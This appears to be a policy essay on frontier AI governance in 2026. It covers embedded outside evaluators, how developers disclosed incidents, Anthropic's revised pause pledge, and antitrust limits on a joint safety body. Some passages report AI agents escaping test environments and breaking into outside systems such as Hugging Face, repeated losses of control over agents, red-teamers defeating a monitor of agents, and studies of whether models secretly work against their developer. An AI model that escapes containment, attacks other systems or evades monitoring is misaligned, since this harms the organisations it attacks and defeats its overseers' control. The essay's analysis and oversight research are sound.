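In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for an industry slowdown and promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators. OpenAI soon made the same promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company followed the safety practices it claimed, and they would report incidents. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as on products.

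Altman replied the day the essay appeared. His post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, endorsed "independent evaluators with employee-like access". Both companies now have outside evaluators, though on quite different terms.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

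On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

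METR has since published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR told readers that the redactions covered some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk, but readers can't judge whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove them.

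OpenAI took longer and offered less. It published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | May publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
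| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Not given | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | May not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

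thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was their main job in Amodei's plan. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't already approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

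Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but former OpenAI safety researchers also think the company has retreated from Altman's promise.

OpenAI promised access without a contract and then delivered some of it, so a rival's example evidently had an effect. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also gave critics something to measure OpenAI against. In September, "employee-like access" could mean almost anything, but by November people could ask why Anthropic's evaluators had rights that OpenAI's did not. An expectation can become more precise this way without a committee to define it. But criticism is the only known consequence OpenAI has faced for falling short, and the original phrase was vague enough for the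 company to choose a narrow scope.

When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and worries that some candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Still, losing good engineers to a rival hurts a company whether or not it has signed a contract. This pressure can only encourage practices that candidates know about, such as admitting evaluators, so it can't do much about a jailbreak that a company keeps hidden.

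### Employees who talked to evaluators

Cooperation among engineers depends on what their managers allow. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

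Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the employees did share more than the rules allowed, OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. Either way, others at the company now have a reason to avoid the informal conversations through which norms are supposed to develop. A written list of what engineers may tell evaluators would make those conversations safer for the engineers and give the company a clearer basis for disciplining anyone who shared more than the list allowed.

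In the same month as the dismissals, however, OpenAI let outsiders publish unfavorable findings about its safeguards. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR published the results on 22 October.

### When developers disclosed incidents

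Developers faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when they had to decide whether to admit that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own.

The table lists the known dates in order of disclosure. The date a company knew is usually missing, though it matters most for judging the company's conduct.

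| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected or the public | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had reported the attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI, tests run by two outside partners | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | The partners identified the incidents |
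| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | September | A press report |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | Unknown |

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, gives 20 July as the day the company found that its agents were probably responsible. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates the public announcement to the next day. This was fast, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. OpenAI could only have hidden its own part, and Hugging Face's investigators might then have exposed it.

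In the Medicare case, nobody else had announced the break-in before OpenAI learned of it in August. OpenAI then took at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, to tell the Australian government. These are the only two rows in which both the date of knowledge and the date of disclosure are known. OpenAI was quicker to disclose in the earlier case, so the two cases don't show that it was getting faster, although the victim's announcement in the earlier case may explain the whole difference.

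Measuring disclosure delays from the date of the incident would be misleading. Google confirmed its May incident at least three months later, and Anthropic's earliest breach was at least three months old when the company disclosed it. But anything a company finds by searching its old records after a rival's accident will be months old, even if the company discloses it the same day. A growing delay could therefore mean that companies were searching more thoroughly.

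The table also leaves out incidents that companies have not disclosed, so it cannot be used to estimate how many incidents developers have concealed.

### Whether disclosures became fuller

Developers published some information about misuse before 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic published reports in March and August 2025 about people who had tried to use Claude for malicious purposes. Those reports covered outsiders whom the company had caught. The 2026 disclosures were more awkward because the companies had to explain failures in their own tests. This suggests the companies had become more open, though they may have had fewer such failures to report in 2025.

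OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack. Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit initially had two days at the company and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's breaches too. Two rivals have therefore let in the same investigator after their accidents, which could be the start of an industry custom.

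A much larger number comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint states that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected and published its findings, but it is unclear how many of the cases it had described publicly.

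The lawsuit also shows how disclosure can hurt a company. Bonta used OpenAI's own figure against it when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, changes to OpenAI's practices, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. Courts may count violations differently, and it could cost OpenAI far more to change how it tests models or give up profits under a court order.

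Other developers may decide to tell the state less, as the Frontier Model Forum feared. But if candid companies were immune from legal action, a developer could repeatedly run dangerous tests and protect itself by reporting the results. The aviation scheme guards against this by limiting pilots' protection. Under similar limits, a break-in at another company would probably not be protected, but a near miss could be.

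### Whether companies followed one another

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made the first four disclosures in the table within 16 days. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's revelations as setting off a wave of admissions. This fits the idea that companies imitate each other, plausibly because each new admission does less harm to the company that makes it. The first developer to admit a break-in looks uniquely careless, but by the fourth admission the public has learned that the problem is common.

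OpenAI has used this argument in its defence. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Rivals' disclosures made that claim easier to defend. In the reporting game, S is the payoff from reporting while a rival conceals, and it applies most to whoever goes first. A body whose members reported on the same day each month would remove much of the disadvantage of going first.

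But the companies may have been reacting to the Hugging Face attack instead of to one another. The attack gave every developer reason to check its own test environments, and several could have found incidents at about the same time. Google's case also counts against simple imitation, since it confirmed its incident only in September, after a press report and well after three rivals had disclosed theirs.

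### Other reasons to be open

Journalists probably deserve some of the credit. They prompted Google's confirmation, and other companies could see that a story might appear whether they spoke or not. A free press raises q, the chance that somebody discovers a concealed incident, but it does so unevenly because reporters depend on victims noticing an intrusion and employees being willing to talk. Dismissing employees over contacts with outsiders may lower q.

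Legal pressure increased during the same months. California's law on reporting critical safety incidents had been in force since January, though many test failures fall outside its definition of an incident. By October, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI laboratories and Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena. OpenAI also linked its embedded assessors to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro. It announced the assessors on the day California sued, but it had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit can't have been the original reason for them.

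Anthropic may also have had investors in mind. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. A company about to sell shares has reason to reveal serious problems early, because investors who learn of them afterwards may sue. It may also want a reputation for caution. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that the essay by Amodei was marketing for the sale, but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

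Developers' motives for disclosing incidents are hard to separate, because they all became stronger in the second half of 2026. The motives matter for the design of a joint body because developers that disclosed incidents out of a shared sense of obligation will probably continue when public attention fades, while those that did so because of journalists, prosecutors and investors may stop. The best evidence for a norm would be a company promptly disclosing an embarrassing incident that no victim, reporter or official was likely to discover. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July might qualify, but judging that requires knowing when the company found the breaches and what led it to look.

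### A promise that gave way to competition

Anthropic weakened its best-known promise under competitive pressure. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. Under a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

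The headline gives the company's aim. The new condition suggests the company believes that if a careful developer stops while a close rival continues, the careful one loses its influence and the dangerous technology arrives anyway. Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay, where he wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives people of its benefits. He also called it reckless to build AI too fast.

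This reasoning may be sound for a company acting alone. But it means the promise applies when Anthropic is far ahead and would lose least by pausing. It lapses when the race is close, which is when Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be hardest.

Anthropic had changed a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus under the third level in May 2025, it had not published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Those thresholds were less specific than the original promise, which had also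 covered tests for early warning signs.

A company that writes its own rule can rewrite it because the rule has become inconvenient or because the company has learned something new, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. If Anthropic had made the pause pledge in a contract with OpenAI and Google, it would have needed their consent to change it. It would also have had less reason to change it, since its closest rivals would have had to pause too.

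Advocates of norms can fairly reply that the pledge was never an emergent norm, because Anthropic wrote it alone and no group of companies had come to expect a pause from one another. Some voluntary restraints also survive competition. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and thezvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, though not always. But the promises that developers have kept so far, such as admitting evaluators, have mostly led to embarrassment and some loss of secrecy, while Anthropic could have lost its place among the leaders by keeping the pause pledge.

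Less than seven months after the new policy took effect, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if he thinks restraint works only when rivals also show it. He also wrote that voluntary cooperation on standards would work better if permanent evaluators could verify what each company was doing.

### Whether norms can form in time

The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In the four months after the attack, developers admitted several other incidents, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought in embedded evaluators. They did more in those months than in most of the Forum's first two years, which supports the hope that companies can learn from an accident before a catastrophe happens.

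Anthropic's breaches began in April, Google's incident happened in May, and the Medicare break-in followed in June. If the companies had recognised these incidents and warned each other at once, OpenAI might have strengthened its test environment before July. It is unclear whether any of them sent such a warning through the Forum's confidential channel.

They may not have known. OpenAI says it did not know about the Medicare break-in until August. If so, goodwill or a fine for concealment would not have helped, but a duty to keep and check records of what agents do might have. A joint body could impose that duty from its first day, and members would probably resist it less than a duty to pause.

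By Amodei's own forecast, developers have little time. In September 2026, he warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The earliest date in that range is March 2027. If Apollo started work when OpenAI announced the project, its four months of work will also end that month, and it will still have to publish its reports. OpenAI and the other developers would then have to learn from the results and agree on what to expect of one another. Amodei may be wrong about the timing, but the Forum took from July 2023 to March 2025 just to sign its information-sharing agreement.

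Frequent small failures could speed up learning, but only if each company shared its cases soon after they happened. Eighty losses of control at one company would then give six developers plenty of practice at writing warnings, reproducing flaws and judging whether a rival had been candid. The record of 2026 does not show that companies shared cases this promptly.

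## Antitrust law and the companies outside the group

Developers may also share less than they could because they fear an antitrust suit. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and a joint safety body depends on such agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that American courts would probably uphold most cooperation on safety, but that companies may avoid it anyway because they lack clear guidance on what the law allows.

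The duties that could do most to slow a race between developers carry the greatest antitrust risk. A developer that promises to tell its rivals about jailbreaks can still decide what to sell and when. If it promises to hold back a new model until its rivals agree that the model is safe, it gives up that decision, and customers may have to wait for a better product. A written contract makes the promise easier to prove in court, and a fine for breaking it makes the delay more likely.

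### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show that companies made an agreement. A developer that independently decides to delay a model doesn't violate the section, even if its rivals later do the same. But an unwritten understanding between two competitors counts as an agreement.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se" and condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or produce less, and a court will usually refuse to consider whether the competitors had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

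Safety is a weaker defence against an antitrust claim than it may seem. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to submit competitive bids, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that nobody can defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. One of the antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Members of a safety body would probably do better to argue that their cooperation gives customers more reliable models.

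Organisations that write technical standards usually stay within the law, because common standards help buyers compares products. The legal risk arises when some members use a standard against a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. A jury found that this violated antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. A safety body can reduce this risk by letting outsiders comment on its tests, preventing any group of companies from controlling the vote, and hearing appeals. Under a 2004 federal law, courts must judge standards organisations with such procedures by the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. This protection doesn't extend to the companies that take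 part.

Joint punishment is riskier. In the 1930s, a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It audited members' books and fined those who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court ruled against the arrangement in 1941, although the designers said they were only protecting themselves from piracy. A safety body with inspectors and fines would slightly resemble the guild. The resemblance would be much stronger if members also refused to deal with developers that failed the body's tests.

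Expelling a member is not automatically illegal. In 1985 the Supreme Court decided a case about a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that the rule of reason normally applies, except when the group has market power or controls something companies need to compete. Six leading developers might well fit that description. The more useful their warnings become, the more easily an expelled developer could argue that it can't compete without them.

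### Which duties are risky

Felstead compares the four ways to organise a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and similar ones. The other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work too, until someone has investigated and adequate precautions are in place.

If the other developers pause voluntarily, without having promised to, there is little legal risk. If all of them sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because they have agreed to produce less. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause whenever the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. Felstead thinks this could still work like a joint restriction, although objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue for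 the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, the companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The table extends this comparison to other duties. Felstead's analysis supports the ratings for warnings, common tests and delays. The ratings for fines, expulsion and refusals to deal are inferences from the court cases.

| Duty or penalty | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
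| Warning members about a particular jailbreak | Low | Including prices, customers' details or release dates |
| Running common safety tests | Low | Letting some members design the tests to hurt a rival |
| Fining a member that hides an incident | Low to moderate | Letting competitors decide who pays |
| Expelling a member | Moderate | Giving it no hearing, or cutting it off from something essential |
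| Refusing to deal with developers that fail the tests | High | Persuading cloud providers or customers to join in |
| Pausing when a common auditor fails a rival's model | High | Leaving the auditor's decision to members' discretion |
| Agreeing directly to delay releases | Highest | Discussing prices or market shares at the same meetings |

The antitrust risk of a fine depends largely on what the fine enforces. Even a $100 million fine for hiding a break-in leaves a company free to release whatever it likes, whereas a $1 million fine for releasing a model early helps enforce a joint delay. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could test models before release at fairly low risk if each developer could still ignore the result. If its founders agree that a model must wait until it passes, they have restricted output, which is much harder to defend under antitrust law.

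### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They say it began in July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI,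 and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety. They object to the companies deciding this together, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

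The distinction between individual and collective restraint is legally sound, but it leaves the companies with the collective action problem that joint bodies are meant to solve, because a developer that slows down alone may fall behind.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives' praise for an essay may not amount to one. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The plaintiffs could cite this as evidence of contact, but companies can discuss risks without agreeing to delay anything. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown cost them money.

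Antitrust damages could be large, because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5% for six months. Each subscriber lost $6, so the total loss is $60 million and the companies owe $180 million. That is more than the default fine for concealment in the invented four-rule body.

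SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and have the claims against it heard in private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had an illegal agreement.

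Developers also face a suit for moving too fast. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the nonprofits won, the companies would be stopping under a court order, so they should have little to fear from antitrust law.

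### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if no official took part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. They may both be right, because they seem to have different activities in mind. A company can admit outside evaluators without a waiver. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is close to the bottom of the table.

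The request met opposition in Washington, including from Senator Josh Hawley. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies wanted protection from competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan said that AI has no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

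The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the department was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators seeking a broad exemption.

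On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on how companies should manage AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as covering how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. The memo cites the White House Accord, and companies get credit under it for detecting problems early enough to fix and report them. That may encourage reports to the government, but it doesn't clarify what rivals may agree with each other.

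The Accord might help its signatories a little. They promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they can argue that the President knew about and approved of the meetings. His administration would find it awkward to sue over the meetings alone. Private plaintiffs would not have that problem. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government officials was no defence. A promise to develop standards also doesn't amount to permission to delay products.

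### Felstead's remedies

Felstead suggests two changes to legislation and two things the agencies could do under existing law. The first is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies of a project can also limit their liability to actual damages. In the subscription example, they would owe $60 million instead of $180 million. Joint tests of jailbreaks would probably qualify already, but the act excludes agreements to restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would exempt pauses from this exclusion if they have narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, also finds that the act gives only partial protection.

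Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical details of cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce "frontier model risk". Felstead favours this proposal. The exemption would suit a warning about a jailbreak, but its wording doesn't obviously cover a promise to delay a release.

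The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines on cooperation among competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful, for example if the companies together held no more than 20% of the market. Leading AI developers could hardly have met that test, so Felstead proposes a safe harbour written for AI safety research.

A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead thinks developers may fear the last answer, because they would have drawn attention to themselves and be no better informed. The department can still change its mind after a favourable reply, and neither a reply nor guidelines would prevent a private suit. According to Mondaq, however, courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive.

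Most of the specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One preferred guidance because agencies can easily change it when the technology changes. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

### Companies that stay outside

Smaller and foreign developers have similar suspicions. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading American laboratories a "cartel", says the dispute is partly over "whose interests the rules are protecting", as CNA reports. Cohere would have reason to worry if the founders of a joint body set its tests. A rule requiring $50 million of safety testing for each new model might be a minor expense for Google but more than a small competitor could pay. Yet the same testing may be necessary if the small company's model is just as dangerous.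 A body could partly answer this objection by applying its rules only to models with dangerous abilities and publishing its reasons for each threshold.

Meta would object even if the rules were fair, because it wants each company to answer for its own products. According to ETV Bharat, Meta doesn't want any private or public body to govern AI safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Leaving safety to each company avoids antitrust trouble and lets companies try different methods. The European Union's antitrust chief also sees competition as a way to reduce AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But TWA's pilots didn't know about a danger that United had already discovered, and they wouldn't have learned of it just because each airline was responsible for its own safety. Meta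 seems to accept this to some extent, since it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Some duties suit these developers poorly because they can't cut off a user who runs the model on his own computer or make him install a repaired version. Tests before release matter more for them because they can't take a model back. A rule that requires developers to keep control of their models after release would in effect ban open-weight releases, so these companies have good reason to want a say before anyone writes it.

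Chinese developers have further reasons for distrust. Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, and the Forum's members have reportedly worked together against Chinese laboratories that copy their models. Tom's Hardware reports that the state-run China Daily compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its rules before saying who is invited. The newspaper may not speak for Chinese developers, but they could reasonably make the same complaint.

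Non-members weaken a body based on rules because they can keep working while members wait. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total of about 1.6%. Six of them join a body and halve their risk, which brings the total down to 1.0%. If the two outsiders then attract more customers and investment, rush their work and raise their own risk to 0.5% each, the total returns to 1.6%. A body that slows only its members could therefore achieve less than its own records suggest.

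Companies outside the group also weaken a body based on norms. Their engineers do not attend the meetings where members learn what a useful warning contains, and members do not know whom to call at those companies in an emergency. Outside companies owe members no favours and have no reputation among them to protect. If they join later, they may have to learn the norms during an incident, whereas existing members learned them from minor jailbreaks.

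Members could send non-members urgent warnings, which would protect the public and make a boycott claim less likely. But expulsion is a weak threat if developers can get every warning without belonging. Members could partly solve this by telling everyone about the most dangerous flaws and reserving joint research, testing tools and routine warnings for themselves. They would then have to rely on fines to punish a member that hid a serious flaw.

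### Informal agreements and government supervision

Under antitrust law, informal norms have only a small advantage over written rules for warnings about jailbreaks. Companies that sign nothing leave less evidence, but written rules are fairly safe and can help engineers avoid discussing release dates or customers. The research act's guarantee of the rule of reason also applies to people making or carrying out a contract, as Felstead points out, so an unwritten arrangement might get less protection than a written one.

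Companies are more tempted to stay informal when they want to delay a release. Suppose two chief executives can't safely sign a contract to wait three months, so they let each other know over dinner that each will wait if the other does. That is still an agreement, and it is as illegal as a signed contract. But outsiders can't tell what they agreed, whether either broke it, or whether they were holding back a dangerous model or protecting sales of an old one. In such cases, legal risk mostly makes coordination harder to see. A developer may lawfully wait in the hope that others will follow, but if rivals jointly punish a developer that doesn't wait, a court may well conclude that they had an agreement.

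Government supervision could let companies accept stronger duties openly, but two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show that this depends heavily on the supervisor's powers. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange for making its members cut their telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust suit because the SEC had direct authority over them. A safety body that wanted similar protection would need a law under which an agency could review its rules and expulsions. The three companies planning SAFA originally wanted federal oversight, and without it they lack both an enforcer and a possible legal defence.

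Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Such an agreement might allow a supervised pause without a new law, but only if the President wanted one. Trump has rejected calls for limits on AI.

An agency could still approve rules that protect the largest companies, as Ferguson fears. It would have to judge membership rules and thresholds for itself, and smaller developers would need a way to challenge them. The agency could apply the same duties to Meta and Cohere when they sell models in the United States, whether or not they had joined the body. It would have much less power over a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights online.
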